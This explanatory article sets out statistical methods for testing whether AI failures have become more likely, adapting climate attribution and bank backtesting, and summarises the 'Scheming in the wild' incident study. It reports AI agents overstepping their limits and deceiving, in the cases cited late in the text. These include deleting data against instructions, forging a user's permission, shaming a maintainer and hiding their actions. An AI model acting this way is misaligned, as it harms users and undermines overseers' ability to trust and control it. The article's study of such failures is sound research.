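# Testing claims that AI development changed the probability of rare, unprecedented failures

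## What it means for a rare failure to have become more likely

An AI system fails when it does something harmful or unauthorised that its developer or user did not intend. For example, a coding assistant might delete a database that nobody asked it to touch. Most kinds of failure are common enough that developers find them in testing, but a few are so rare that they appear only after millions of uses. In the 2026 cases, AI agents (systems that act on a computer rather than only writing text) broke into outside organisations' machines. After a rare failure like this, people tend to say that larger models or wider deployment made such failures more likely.

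To say that a rare failure has become more likely is to make a claim about its probability, which can't be estimated from a single event. Climate scientists have the same difficulty with heatwaves and floods. In the field of extreme event attribution, they study whether human activity made a particular kind of weather more likely. Most of the vocabulary for asking the same question about AI comes from that field, and the rest comes from the statistics of rare events and recent work at AI laboratories. No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to AI incidents, meaning failures that someone noticed, reported and recorded.

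### Rate and count

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, which developers can count in tasks, conversations or agent-hours. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Anthropic gives such a rate in the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Its monitoring found clear cases of earlier versions covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher in other kinds of use.

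Now suppose that an agent fails in some specified way once in every 10 million tasks, and that its users give it 1 million tasks a month. Write p for the failure rate and N for the number of tasks. Each task passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent of each other, all N of them pass without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

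With p at one in 10 million and N at 1 million, the chance of at least one failure in a month is 9.5%.

Then the developer ships a better model and the product takes off. The failure rate halves, to one in 20 million, while use grows twentyfold, to 20 million tasks a month. The chance of at least one failure in a month is now 63%. Every single task is safer than it was, and a month without a failure has gone from the normal case to the less likely one. Taking the two changes one at a time gives four cases:

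| Chance of at least one failure in a month | 1 million tasks | 20 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 1 failure per 10 million tasks | 9.5% | 86% |
| New model, 1 failure per 20 million tasks | 4.9% | 63% |

The formula simplifies when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then very nearly −p and (1 − p)^N is very nearly e^(−Np). The product Np is the expected number of failures, usually written λ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−λ). In the example, λ rises from 0.1 to 1, and the approximation error is negligible. The same reasoning gives the chance of exactly k failures, e^(−λ)λ^k / k!, which is the Poisson distribution. With λ at 1, a month brings no failure 37% of the time, one failure 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A month with no failures followed by a month with two is therefore weak evidence that the probability of failure has changed.

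The calculation rests on two assumptions, and both are doubtful for AI. One is that every task carries the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and gives each query its own elicitation probability, p_i, which is the chance that the query makes the model show a given behaviour. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where the product is the chance that every query passes safely. When all the p_i are equal, this is the formula above. When they differ but stay small, their sum takes the place of λ, so the average is enough to work out the monthly risk. But the average doesn't show how the risk is spread across queries. If one query in a million fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, the average is one in 10 million, the same as if every query carried that risk. A test of a thousand queries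 would almost certainly miss the dangerous one. The paper points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so failures that never appeared in testing can appear in deployment, even if the two sets of queries are similar.

The other assumption is that failures are independent. Many people use the same model at the same time, so a flaw that affects one user may affect the rest. If failures come in batches of five, an expected count of one failure a month means 0.2 batches a month, and the chance of at least one failure in a month drops from 63% to 18%. Someone who counts each failure in a batch as separate evidence will be far too confident that something has changed.

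### Thresholds, return intervals and a moving probability

People mostly worry about large failures. An exceedance is an observation above a threshold that the analyst fixed in advance. If the worst accidental deletion in last year's records destroyed 400 files, the analyst can set the threshold at 400, and a deletion of 401 files this year is an exceedance. The return interval, the average time or exposure between exceedances, is one divided by their probability.

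The US Geological Survey's explainer *Floods* lists standard return intervals of 100 years for a flood with a 1% chance in any year and five years for one with a 20% chance. These intervals are averages, so two "100-year floods" can come in successive years. The chance of at least one such flood in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The agent's chance of at least one failure in its busy month is also 63%, because the month's 20 million tasks equal one return interval for the new model. Although the agent's return interval doubled from 10 million to 20 million tasks, it shrank from ten months to one in calendar time.

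All of this treats p as fixed, but p often changes over time. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* (2025) illustrates this with the hottest day of each year at Heathrow airport, which exceeded 35 °C in one of the 32 years from 1960 to 1991 and in six of the 33 years from 1992 to 2024. Pooling the whole record gives seven exceedances in 65 years, or 11% a year. But the Society's statistical model, which ties the probability to global warming, gives 4.5% for 1975 and 41.5% for 2025. The pooled figure is therefore too high for the early part of the record and far too low for planning for next summer.

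A probability is non-stationary if it changes during the period in which someone is estimating it. For example, USGS notes that hydrologists must re-estimate flood frequencies after dams or urban development alter a river basin. With AI, p is unlikely to stay constant for long, because developers replace models and users find new uses for them within months. These rapid changes also make it harder to trace a change in p to its cause.

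### Risk compared with a world without the change

A failure has become more likely if its probability is higher than it would have been without the change under study, all else being equal. The situation without the change is the counterfactual. For Heathrow, it is a climate without human influence. Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution*, write p₁ for the probability of the event with the change and p₀ for its probability without it. The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀. A ratio of 2 means that the change made the event twice as likely, a ratio of 1 that it made no difference, and a ratio below 1 that it made the event less likely. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so climate scientists usually estimate p₀ from simulations.

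This ratio has several names. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, prefer "probability ratio" because they use "risk" for the total impact of an event, including how vulnerable people are to it. Diffenbaugh (2020), in *Verification of extreme event attribution*, calls it the attribution ratio and divides the return interval without climate change by the interval with it. This gives the same number because a return interval is the inverse of a probability. The ratio doesn't show how likely the event was to begin with. A failure that goes from one in 10 million tasks to one in 5 million has doubled in probability but is still very rare.

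The attributable fraction is the share of the present risk that the change accounts for. It equals one minus the inverse of the risk ratio, or 1 − p₀ / p₁, so a risk ratio of 2 gives 50%. At Heathrow, the probability was 4.5% in 1975 and 41.5% in 2025, which gives a risk ratio of 9.2 and an attributable fraction of 89%, assuming human influence is the only relevant difference between the two years.

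For the AI agent, the risk ratio depends on the counterfactual. Compared with the original month, when the agent ran on the old model and had little use, the probability of at least one failure rose from 9.5% to 63%, which gives a risk ratio of 6.6 and an attributable fraction of 85%. Compared with a world with the new model and no growth in use, the ratio is 13. Compared with a world where use grew just as much but the developer kept the old model, it is 0.73, so the new model lowered the risk. All three ratios are correct, so a claim such as "AI development made this failure six times more likely" is ambiguous unless its author says what would have stayed the same. The author also has to say whether the ratio compares probabilities or expected counts, because the expected number of failures rose tenfold in the same example. The two measures differ because a probability cannot exceed 100%,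 so the ratio for "at least one failure" levels off as failures become common, while the ratio of expected counts can keep growing.

An attributable fraction of 85% does not necessarily mean there is an 85% chance that the change caused a particular failure in the news. *DADA* (2015), a paper on weather attribution, notes that the fraction can have roughly that meaning, the "probability of necessary causation", under certain assumptions. Epidemiologists are more cautious. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* treats equating the two as a common fallacy. *Causal models in epidemiology* reports a 1988 result by Greenland and Robins that the usual estimate generally understates the share of cases in which the factor played a causal part, partly because a factor can bring forward a case that would have happened later anyway. The fraction can also mislead when comparing AI models. Suppose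 the old model fails on ten tasks in 100 million and the new model fails on ten different ones. The risk ratio is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, although the old model would have made none of the new model's ten failures.

### Unprecedented since when, and in what respect

An unprecedented failure is one that is worse than, or different in kind from, everything on record for a stated earlier period. A shorter period makes more events count as unprecedented, even if their probability has not changed. Diffenbaugh took the most extreme values from 1961 to 2005 as his thresholds and measured how often the years 2006 to 2017 passed them. In an unchanging climate with independent years, any one later year has a 1 in 46 chance of beating a 45-year record and a 1 in 11 chance of beating a ten-year record.

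For AI failures, the number of tasks matters more than the number of years. Suppose AI systems perform 1 million tasks a month in a baseline year and 20 million a month in the next, with the same failure rate per task and the same mix of mild and severe failures. The second year then has 240 million of the 252 million tasks, so there is a 95% chance that the worst failure of the two years happens in it. A new worst failure would be expected, and would be no evidence that tasks had become riskier.

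The claim also has to specify the kind of failure. *Towards reliable extreme weather and climate event attribution* notes that a single event happens only once in exactly the same manner, so its own probability is, strictly speaking, infinitely small. Probabilities attach to classes of events, such as all summers at least as hot as a given one. An agent breaking into one named company by one particular route is too narrow a class to have a history. Classes that narrow would make every failure unprecedented, while a class as broad as "an AI system did some damage" would make none unprecedented. Philip and colleagues define their classes by a single measure of severity, such as a maximum temperature above a set value. They observe that averaging over a larger region reduces the noise and raises the probability ratio, so even the choice of area matters. AI failures have no agreed measure of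 severity. Money lost, records exposed and machines reached would rank the same incidents differently, and a new kind of failure may not fit any of those scales. Whoever tests the claim has to choose the class and the scale before looking at the later data, or the most striking headline will determine the choice.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who calls a failure "more likely than before" may mean that such failures are more frequent, that each use is riskier, or that a named cause made the failure more likely. The first claim is about the number of failures per month, and checking it requires a complete enough record, since incident records can also grow because people report more. The second is about failures per use, so checking it requires a figure for how much use there was. The third requires an estimate of what would have happened without the named cause. In the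 worked example, the first claim is true and the second is false. The third is true if the named cause is growth in use and false if it is the new model.

Climate researchers distinguish detection from attribution. *Climate change and natural disasters* describes detection as establishing that something has changed statistically, without giving a reason, and attribution as then weighing the possible causes against each other. The counts from Heathrow can support detection, but they support attribution only with a further assumption about what else changed between the two periods.

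In its system card, Anthropic calls Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date (alignment being how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want), but also believes that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released. It compares the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does because they hire her for harder climbs. Anthropic attributes the added risk to greater capability and to the new uses that capability allows. This is the company's judgement, not a measured risk ratio, but it shows a weakness in measuring exposure by the number of tasks. A task in which an agent works alone for hours with broad permissions does not involve the same exposure as a short exchange with a person watching. If tasks become ten times longer and the failure rate per task doubles, each task is riskier,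 but the failure rate per agent-hour has fallen by four fifths.

Views differ on how far the evidence can support any of these claims. Some would believe a claim of changed risk only after someone has turned it into a prediction and checked that prediction against data that arrived later. Others think incident records already show a rise, and that waiting for a cleaner test is a mistake. Still others would forecast failures before release by measuring a model's probability of failure on individual queries. Sceptics answer that too few failures are on record to tell a real change in risk from chance.

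## The case for testing each claim on later data

Nobody can check a risk ratio directly, because one of its two probabilities describes a world that never existed. But a claim about the present probability of a failure implies how often that failure should happen over the next month or year, and anyone can wait and count. On this view, an attribution claim is a forecast, and people should believe it only as far as it has passed a test on data its author didn't have.

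Diffenbaugh argued in 2020 that researchers had not yet tested attributions of extreme weather on later data. Forecasters check their predictions against the weather that follows, and climate scientists compare decades-old temperature projections with the record since. Attribution researchers had mostly studied the uncertainty in their methods instead, for example by applying several methods to one event or varying the statistical assumptions. That work is useful, but several methods can agree and all be wrong. He also pointed out that people had begun to use attributions to assign responsibility for damage, which makes it riskier to leave them unchecked.

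### A prediction from 1961–2005, scored on 2006–2017

Diffenbaugh could run the test because his group's published attributions used data only from 1961 to 2005, which left the next twelve years of weather unused. The attributions relied on CMIP5, a coordinated set of simulations by many climate modelling centres, and its historical runs stopped in 2005. He took three yearly measures at each point of a grid over the land of the northern hemisphere: the temperature of the hottest day, the share of precipitation that fell on unusually wet days, and the length of the longest dry spell.

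The threshold at every grid point is its record from 1961–2005, and the next step is to estimate how often that record would fall in a world without the change. Diffenbaugh's group removed the long-term trend from each 45-year series, which leaves the ups and downs from year to year but takes out the warming. They then fitted an extreme value distribution, a curve that describes how the largest values in a series behave, and read off the return interval of the record. Doing the same with the untouched series gives the first attribution ratio:

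attribution ratio (trend) = return interval in the detrended series ÷ return interval in the actual series.

This version needs no climate model, but it also leaves open what caused the trend. The second version replaces the actual series with a constructed one. It takes the difference between simulations with human influence and simulations with natural influences only, and adds that difference to the detrended series:

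attribution ratio (forcing) = return interval in the detrended series ÷ return interval in the detrended series plus simulated human influence.

Climate scientists use "forcing" to mean an outside influence on the climate, such as greenhouse gases or volcanic dust. To show the uncertainty, the group repeatedly resampled blocks of years from each series and recalculated the ratio, producing a range.

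The verification ratio keeps the top half of these fractions and puts the later observations underneath:

verification ratio = return interval in the detrended series, 1961–2005 ÷ return interval observed in 2006–2017.

Twelve years at one place are far too few to measure a return interval of decades, so Diffenbaugh pooled all the grid points in a region. He divided the number of exceedances in the region by the number of grid points times the number of years to get a yearly frequency per place, and the inverse of that frequency is the regional return interval. For the detrended series, he averaged the probabilities over the region before inverting. Averaging the return intervals instead can give a much longer result, because places with very low probabilities dominate the average. For example, if two places have yearly probabilities of 2% and 0.02%, their average probability is 1.01%, which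 means a return interval of 99 years. Their separate return intervals are 50 and 5,000 years, which average 2,525 years.

### How many records should fall if nothing changes

Some records will fall in any climate, so the later count needs a baseline. Take n values from an earlier period and m from a later one, all independent draws from the same distribution and with no ties. The largest of the n + m values is equally likely to sit in any position, so the chance that it falls in the later period is

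m / (n + m).

With 45 earlier and 12 later years, the probability is 12/57, or 21%. The old record should therefore be broken within the twelve years at about one place in five, even if the climate is steady. The expected number of exceedances per place is slightly higher, at 12/46 or 0.26, because several later years may exceed an early record that happened to be low.

One broken record at one place is therefore weak evidence, and pooling places strengthens it only if they are reasonably independent. Among 100 independent places, about 21 should have a new record, with a standard deviation of about four, so a count of 40 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But neighbouring places share heatwaves. If the 100 places behave like five independent ones, a count of 40 is only about one standard deviation above the expected 21.

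*An increase in global daily precipitation records in response to global warming* applies the same idea to rainfall by dividing the number of records in each year by the number expected under stationary conditions. A ratio above 1 points to a rising trend in extremes, and the method works best on regional totals. Rainfall also breaks the assumption about ties, because in most dry places many years have zero rain on any given calendar day. The study therefore compares the wettest day within a 30-day window rather than the rain on one date. Data on AI failures will need a similar adjustment, because most days have none.

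### What the later years showed

The median forcing-based attribution ratio was below 2 for all three measures in the United States, Europe and East Asia. For heat and heavy rain, the later years mostly gave much larger numbers:

| Median ratios in Diffenbaugh's test | United States | Europe | East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day: attribution (forcing) | just above 1 | below 2 | below 2 |
| Hottest day: verification | just below 1 | above 4 | above 2.5 |
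| Wettest days: attribution (forcing) | below 2 | below 2 | below 2 |
| Wettest days: verification | above 3 | above 3 | closer to the attribution ratio |
| Longest dry spell: both ratios | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

In the four cells with a verification ratio above 2.5, more than 95% of that ratio's uncertainty range lay above the median attribution ratio. The trend-based attribution ratios were generally higher than the forcing-based ones but still too low in most of these cases. According to *Global warming influence on extreme weather events has been frequently underestimated* (2020), Stanford University's press release on the paper, predictions from past observations alone missed about half of the extremely hot days in Europe and East Asia.

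The cases with little or no effect matter just as much for the argument, because a test that gave the same result everywhere would be suspicious. For dry spells, the attributions implied almost no human influence, and the later data matched. For the hottest days in the United States, the attributions suggested a small increase and the simulations predicted a large one, but three quarters of the verification ratio's uncertainty range fell below 1. A claim made in 2005 that record hot days were becoming more common there would therefore have done badly over the next twelve years. Diffenbaugh connects this with the "warming hole", a patch of the central and southeastern United States that has warmed less than the rest of the country, for reasons climate scientists still dispute.

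### Was the method wrong, or had the climate moved?

Diffenbaugh says in the press release that he first had a "sinking feeling" that the whole method might be wrong. The gap could have arisen because the prediction comes from a curve fitted at each grid point, while the verification comes from a pooled count over the region. The two might have disagreed even in a steady climate.

To find out, he made the same pooled count for 1986–2005, which overlaps with the data used to make the predictions. Every regional frequency fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its predicted range, and most fell within the middle half. In 2006–2017, however, the frequencies of record hot days in Europe and East Asia and of record wet days in the United States and Europe exceeded the 99th percentile of their predicted ranges.

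This check is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds were set using a period that includes 1986–2005. No year can exceed a maximum it helped set, so the count for those years can include only the record year. Barring ties, each place has one such year, so the frequency could not have exceeded one in 20, or 5% a year, however fast the climate was warming. The count for 2006–2017 had no such limit, so some of the difference between the two periods may come from the limit rather than the weather. The check does show that the curve and the count agree when little is changing.

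The CMIP5 simulations, which also included projections beyond 2005, provide better support. The observed frequencies of record heat and rain in 2006–2017 generally fell within the range the models projected for those years and outside the range they gave for 1986–2005. Natural variability alone would not explain this pattern well, so Diffenbaugh concludes that the growth in forcing between the two periods accounts for most of the gap.

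The lag between the periods produced the underestimate. A ratio calculated from 1961–2005 describes the climate of those years, whose midpoint is 1983, nearly three decades before that of the test period. A modest rise in the average over that time greatly increases the chance of an extreme. If the values follow a normal distribution and the record lies two standard deviations above the mean, the yearly chance of exceeding it is 2.3%, and raising the mean by half a standard deviation increases that chance to 6.7%. The old ratios may therefore have been right for their own time but poor guides to later years. When Diffenbaugh mixed old and new years by extending the test period to 1986–2017, the results mostly fell in between, as expected if the climate had kept changing. He recommends that analysts recalculate such ratios as data arrive and publish values for higher levels of warming in advance.

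### Later data test only half of the claim

The two ratios share a numerator, and this limits what the test can show. Dividing one by the other, and ignoring small effects of the regional averaging, gives

verification ratio ÷ attribution ratio = return interval predicted with the change ÷ return interval observed later.

The detrended return interval cancels out of the comparison. If the detrended series made records look twice as rare as they would be without warming, both ratios would be twice as large as they should be, and the comparison between them would be unchanged. Data from the later years can therefore test the forecast of risk in the actual world, but not the estimate of risk without warming. Confidence in that estimate has to come from other evidence, which in climate science is mainly physics.

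The half of the claim that later data can test is also the harder half to forecast. In *Assessing the reliability of probabilistic event attribution*, Kirchmeier-Young, Wan and colleagues treated one climate model's output as the real world and tested how well other models could estimate its extremes. Return periods varied so much between models that the specific values were often unreliable. Estimates of the relative change in probability were more reliable, but not enough to accept without checking, and the researchers recommend reporting attribution results in mostly qualitative terms. An advocate of testing on later data could reply that a qualitative claim is still a forecast, since "more likely" can turn out to be wrong. However, such a claim is much easier to satisfy than a numerical one.

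Weisheimer, Schaller and colleagues (2017), in *Atmospheric seasonal forecasts of the twentieth century*, propose using a large set of hindcasts, which are forecasts made today for past seasons with known outcomes, to measure the reliability of attribution statements about extreme seasons. If the same model also simulates the counterfactual world without human influence, its record on the hindcasts is some reason to trust that simulation too, though we can only infer that its reliability carries over.

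### Counting exceedances, and checking whether they cluster

Banks have run a simpler version of this test since the 1990s. A bank with a large trading business reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. Supervisors then compare the forecast with the losses that follow, which is called backtesting. If a 1% forecast is correct, losses should exceed it on an average of 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days.

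Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, provided the standard test of whether the count is too far from what the bank forecast. Write p for the forecast probability, T for the number of days and x for the number of exceedances. The test compares how well the observed frequency, x/T, explains the data with how well p does:

LR = 2 ln [ ((1 − x/T) / (1 − p))^(T − x) × ((x/T) / p)^x ].

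LR is zero when the observed frequency equals the forecast and grows as the gap between them widens. If the forecast is right and the days are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For a bank with ten exceedances in 250 days, the observed frequency is 4%, the forecast is 1%, and LR is 12.95. A correct forecast would produce an LR that large far less than 1% of the time. With four exceedances, LR is 0.76. Campbell (2005) notes in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* that a correct forecast would produce an LR at least that large in roughly 38% of years.

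The test often fails to catch bad forecasts. Campbell reports Kupiec's finding that if losses pass the bank's limit on 3% of days instead of the predicted 1%, the test detects the error only 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% of the time with two. Very rare events pose another problem, because the formula involves the logarithm of zero when no exceedance occurs. The Poisson formula still works in that case. It implies that a forecast must predict about three events before the absence of any is evidence against it at the usual 5% level.

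Banking supervisors adopted backtesting despite knowing its statistical limits. In its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), the Basle Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, acknowledged that no single cut-off would both spare most accurate models and catch most inaccurate ones, so it divided the results of a 250-day test into three zones. Up to four exceedances put a model in the green zone, which raises no concern. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank must show that its model is sound to avoid a higher capital requirement. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors should normally presume that the model has a problem. The committee argued that a clear but imperfect standard is better than pure judgement or a standard that gives banks no reason to improve. The same argument can also be made for asking AI developers to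 publish forecasts before there is enough data to test them reliably.

A forecast can produce the right total number of exceedances and still be bad if they come in runs. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) added a test for this. Its simplest form checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another one. Suppose the ten exceedances fall in two runs of five, away from the start and end of the year. Then eight of the ten days that follow an exceedance are exceedances themselves (80%), compared with two of the 239 days that follow a quiet day (0.8%). If the days were independent, both shares should be near 4%. The bank's forecast failed to adjust after the first bad day of each run.

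The test detects only the kind of dependence it is designed to detect. Campbell points out that comparing adjacent days would miss a dependence on what happened a week earlier. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, show that Christoffersen's version is unsuitable when variability follows a regular cycle, as it does over a trading day. AI use may well have cycles too, for instance between weekdays and weekends, and an analyst who overlooked them could mistake the extra failures on a busy Monday for evidence that one failure makes another more likely. Clustering also affects how a high count should be interpreted. The Basle Committee notes that a sudden shift in the markets can produce many exceedances within a short time, all for the same reason, and that supervisors might then respond differently than they would to separate incidents.

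### The procedure for AI failures

Most of the steps have a fairly natural AI version, except for one:

| In the climate study | For AI failures |
|---|---|
| Grid point | A product or deployment, from a list fixed in advance |
| Year | A block of equal exposure, such as 1 million tasks |
| Hottest day of the year | The worst failure in the block, on a fixed scale of severity |
| Record for 1961–2005 | The worst failure in the baseline blocks of that product |
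| Detrended series | The baseline record with the effect of the named cause taken out, or results from an older model still in service |
| Simulation without human influence | Nothing comparable |

Use grows so quickly that the record has to be divided into blocks of exposure instead of years. With blocks of 1 million tasks, the earlier example of a twentyfold rise in use gives n = 12 and m = 240, and m / (n + m) is still 95%. Many blocks will contain no failures, so they will tie, like dry days in a rainfall record. The baseline formula then gives only an upper limit, and if a product's early record contains no failures, its first failure counts as an exceedance even if it is trivial. Larger blocks help, as does a severity scale that includes near-misses.

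The analyst should fix the list of products in advance, along with the class of failure and the severity scale, because choosing a product for its failure can make that failure look especially rare. The same problem arose with the heatwave of June 2021, when the temperature in Lytton, British Columbia, beat the old record by almost 5 °C. A rapid study used a region chosen because of the heatwave, so *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves* later used a predetermined set of regions.

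Suppose an analyst follows 40 products over five later blocks each, which makes 200 product-blocks. The detrended records imply one exceedance in 20 blocks, and the analyst claims that a new generation of models has doubled the risk to one in 10. The attribution ratio is then 2, and the forecast is 20 exceedances, compared with 10 if nothing had changed. If 40 occur, the observed return interval is five blocks, so the verification ratio is 20 ÷ 5, or 4. Kupiec's LR for the forecast is 17.8. Risk apparently rose, as the analyst claimed, but by more than the forecast doubling.

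That conclusion assumes 200 independent chances, but AI products are not independent. Many run on a handful of underlying models from a few developers, so one faulty update can reach dozens of products on the same day. If the 40 exceedances came in batches of ten, the analyst has seen four batches where the forecast implied two, and chance alone would produce four or more about 14% of the time. Most of the information in the 40 products was about the same few models, so the sample was effectively smaller than it looked. Climate scientists face a milder form of this problem, because Europe and East Asia have partly separate weather. Counting by developer or underlying model would better reflect the number of independent chances, but it would leave very few units to pool, and sceptics object that short records can produce false attributions.

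The more serious gap is the lack of a counterfactual. *Advancing research on compound weather and climate events* describes two ways to estimate one in climate science. Researchers can simulate the world with and without the cause, or they can fit the event's probability to a measure that tracks the cause, such as global mean temperature. Simulation relies on models of the climate system's physics. According to the National Academies' *Methods of Event Attribution* (2016), researchers can change one input, such as the level of greenhouse gases, and simulate 1,000 years to collect more extremes than any real record holds. The report also notes that a model that reproduces ordinary weather well may still not reproduce extremes. AI has no equations that anyone could use to calculate how often agents would have failed this year if developers had trained them differently or if fewer people had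 used them.

The second way needs only data, but the National Academies consider it justified only when independent evidence links the chosen measure to the cause. Otherwise the analyst may attribute a trend to the wrong cause. Global temperature meets this condition because decades of separate research tie its rise to human activity. No measure of AI development has such evidence behind it. Capability, number of users, length of tasks, permissions and the habit of reporting failures have all tended to grow together, so removing the trend in one also removes much of the trend in the others. An analyst therefore couldn't tell from the data whether the result represents a world without larger models or a world with less use.

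An older model still in service makes a better comparison, because both models are in use during the same months and amid much the same publicity. Developers can also rerun an old model on new tasks, which climate scientists can't do with the atmosphere of 1961. But customers who keep an old model may be more cautious than those who switch, and measuring the rate of a failure that happens once in 10 million tasks would take tens of millions of runs.

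Another difficulty is that use changes during the test, and backtesting at banks offers a partial remedy. Traders buy and sell all day, so a loss may exceed the forecast because the bank's holdings changed, not because the risk model was wrong. The Basle Committee therefore urges banks to develop two tests, one on their actual results and one on the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's holdings. An AI developer could also score its forecast twice, on all later tasks and on a sample reweighted to match the mix of tasks at the time of the forecast. If the forecast fails only on the full set, it probably missed a change in use. If it fails on both, the problem is with the model's failure rate itself or with how the developer estimated it.

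Only parts of this procedure are used in practice. OpenAI has compared forecasts of its own models' failure rates with the rates observed after release, which is the scoring step without the counterfactual. Nobody appears to have fixed a list of products, a severity scale and a threshold and then waited for the later data. Waiting is also harder here than it was for Diffenbaugh, because the climate changed slowly enough over the twelve test years to leave a clear result. An AI developer may replace its model before even a few exceedances have accumulated, so no single forecast would get a fair test. The developer could still publish a forecast with each release, stated for a given amount and kind of use, and score all the forecasts together. That would test the developer's forecasting method, even if each model's record were too short to judge.

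## The case that incident records already show a rise

Waiting for later data is risky because, if AI agents really are failing more often, people will have trusted them with more files, money and passwords by the time anyone has counted enough exceedances. Drug regulators face the same problem and don't wait for certainty. Britain's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report their own reactions to medicines, and the reports are useful warnings even though nobody can verify each one. Some researchers think there is now similar evidence about AI. Users keep posting screenshots of agents that disobey or deceive them, the number of credible cases has grown much faster than discussion of them, and in 2026 laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems.

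### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Most of the numbers come from one project. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched X (formerly Twitter) for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, where an AI system goes against its user's wishes or hides something, but not necessarily both. The broader category suits the question of failure rates because an agent that deletes a customer's database has failed whether it was scheming or confused, and the authors concede that it is often hard to tell which.

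The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word for misbehaviour or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 such posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, told to keep anything borderline, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. These are posts that passed a deliberately loose filter, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts.

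A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To count, a post needed at least a 5, which meant that a transcript or screenshot had to show the behaviour clearly and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than an ordinary mistake. The researchers instructed the model to choose the lower score when unsure and to give zero to any post without a transcript. Only 895 posts from real-world use passed, about one in 200. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. One of these combined 112 posts about an agent that kept deleting a woman's emails after she told it to stop.

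Most of the 698 cases are modest. The model gave 516 of them a score of 5, 152 a 6, 29 a 7 and one an 8. In the top-scoring case, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a change offered by an agent, and the agent then wrote and published a blog post shaming him. In other cases, Claude Code destroyed a company's online infrastructure along with two and a half years of student work, and another Claude agent forged a message from its user to give itself permission to deploy a website. The authors found no catastrophic incident, and most of the damage was small or reversible.

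To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. The researchers chose the 52 posts to include clear examples, so this check is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms among 183,420 posts. But a steady rate of false alarms would have made the growth look smaller than it was. If the model wrongly counted one post in 1,000 as an incident, false alarms would account for about 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month and 53 of the 319 in the last, and genuine incidents would have risen nearly eightfold instead of fivefold.

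### What the controls leave of the growth

Incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last "months" of the study, from 65 to 319, with both periods lasting 32 days. A rise like this could simply mean that people were talking more about misbehaving AI, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared it with two measures of discussion. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose only about 1.3-fold. Incidents per filtered post nearly tripled.

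The authors also fitted a Poisson regression, which models the expected number of incidents on each day as

expected incidents = e^(α + βt),

where t is the number of days since the start and β is the daily growth rate. They estimated β at 0.013. Over 30 days that compounds to e^(0.39), or growth of about 47% a month. They then added the daily volume of both kinds of post to the model as controls, and β fell to 0.008. This is e^(0.24) over 30 days, or about 27% a month. Between the midpoints of the first and last months, which are 120 days apart, the first coefficient implies a 4.8-fold rise and the second a 2.6-fold rise.

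The controls remove a good part of the growth, but plenty remains. According to the Poisson model, if the remaining trend were zero, chance would produce a coefficient this large less than once in a billion tries. That probability is too low, because the daily counts varied 1.8 times as much as a Poisson model allows. The study's refitted model, which allows for the extra variation, gives a probability of 0.006, still well below the usual 5% level. Both versions treat the 152 days as independent. If one alarming screenshot prompts other users to post theirs over the following week, the study contains less independent evidence than the number of days suggests.

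### The count since March

The project now runs continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its July figures made headlines, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The exact counts, 306 in July after 158 in June, appear in Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), which also gives a total of 1,664 for 2026. Dividing by the length of each period puts them on the same scale as the study:

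| Period | Incidents | Days | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 13 November to 8 February | 314 | 88 | 3.6 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 32 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 30 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 31 | 9.9 |

July's incident rate was therefore no higher than that of February and March. The rate may have reached a record in a slightly later window. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written news brief and so a weak source, gives 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, which is only 13% above the February and March rate.

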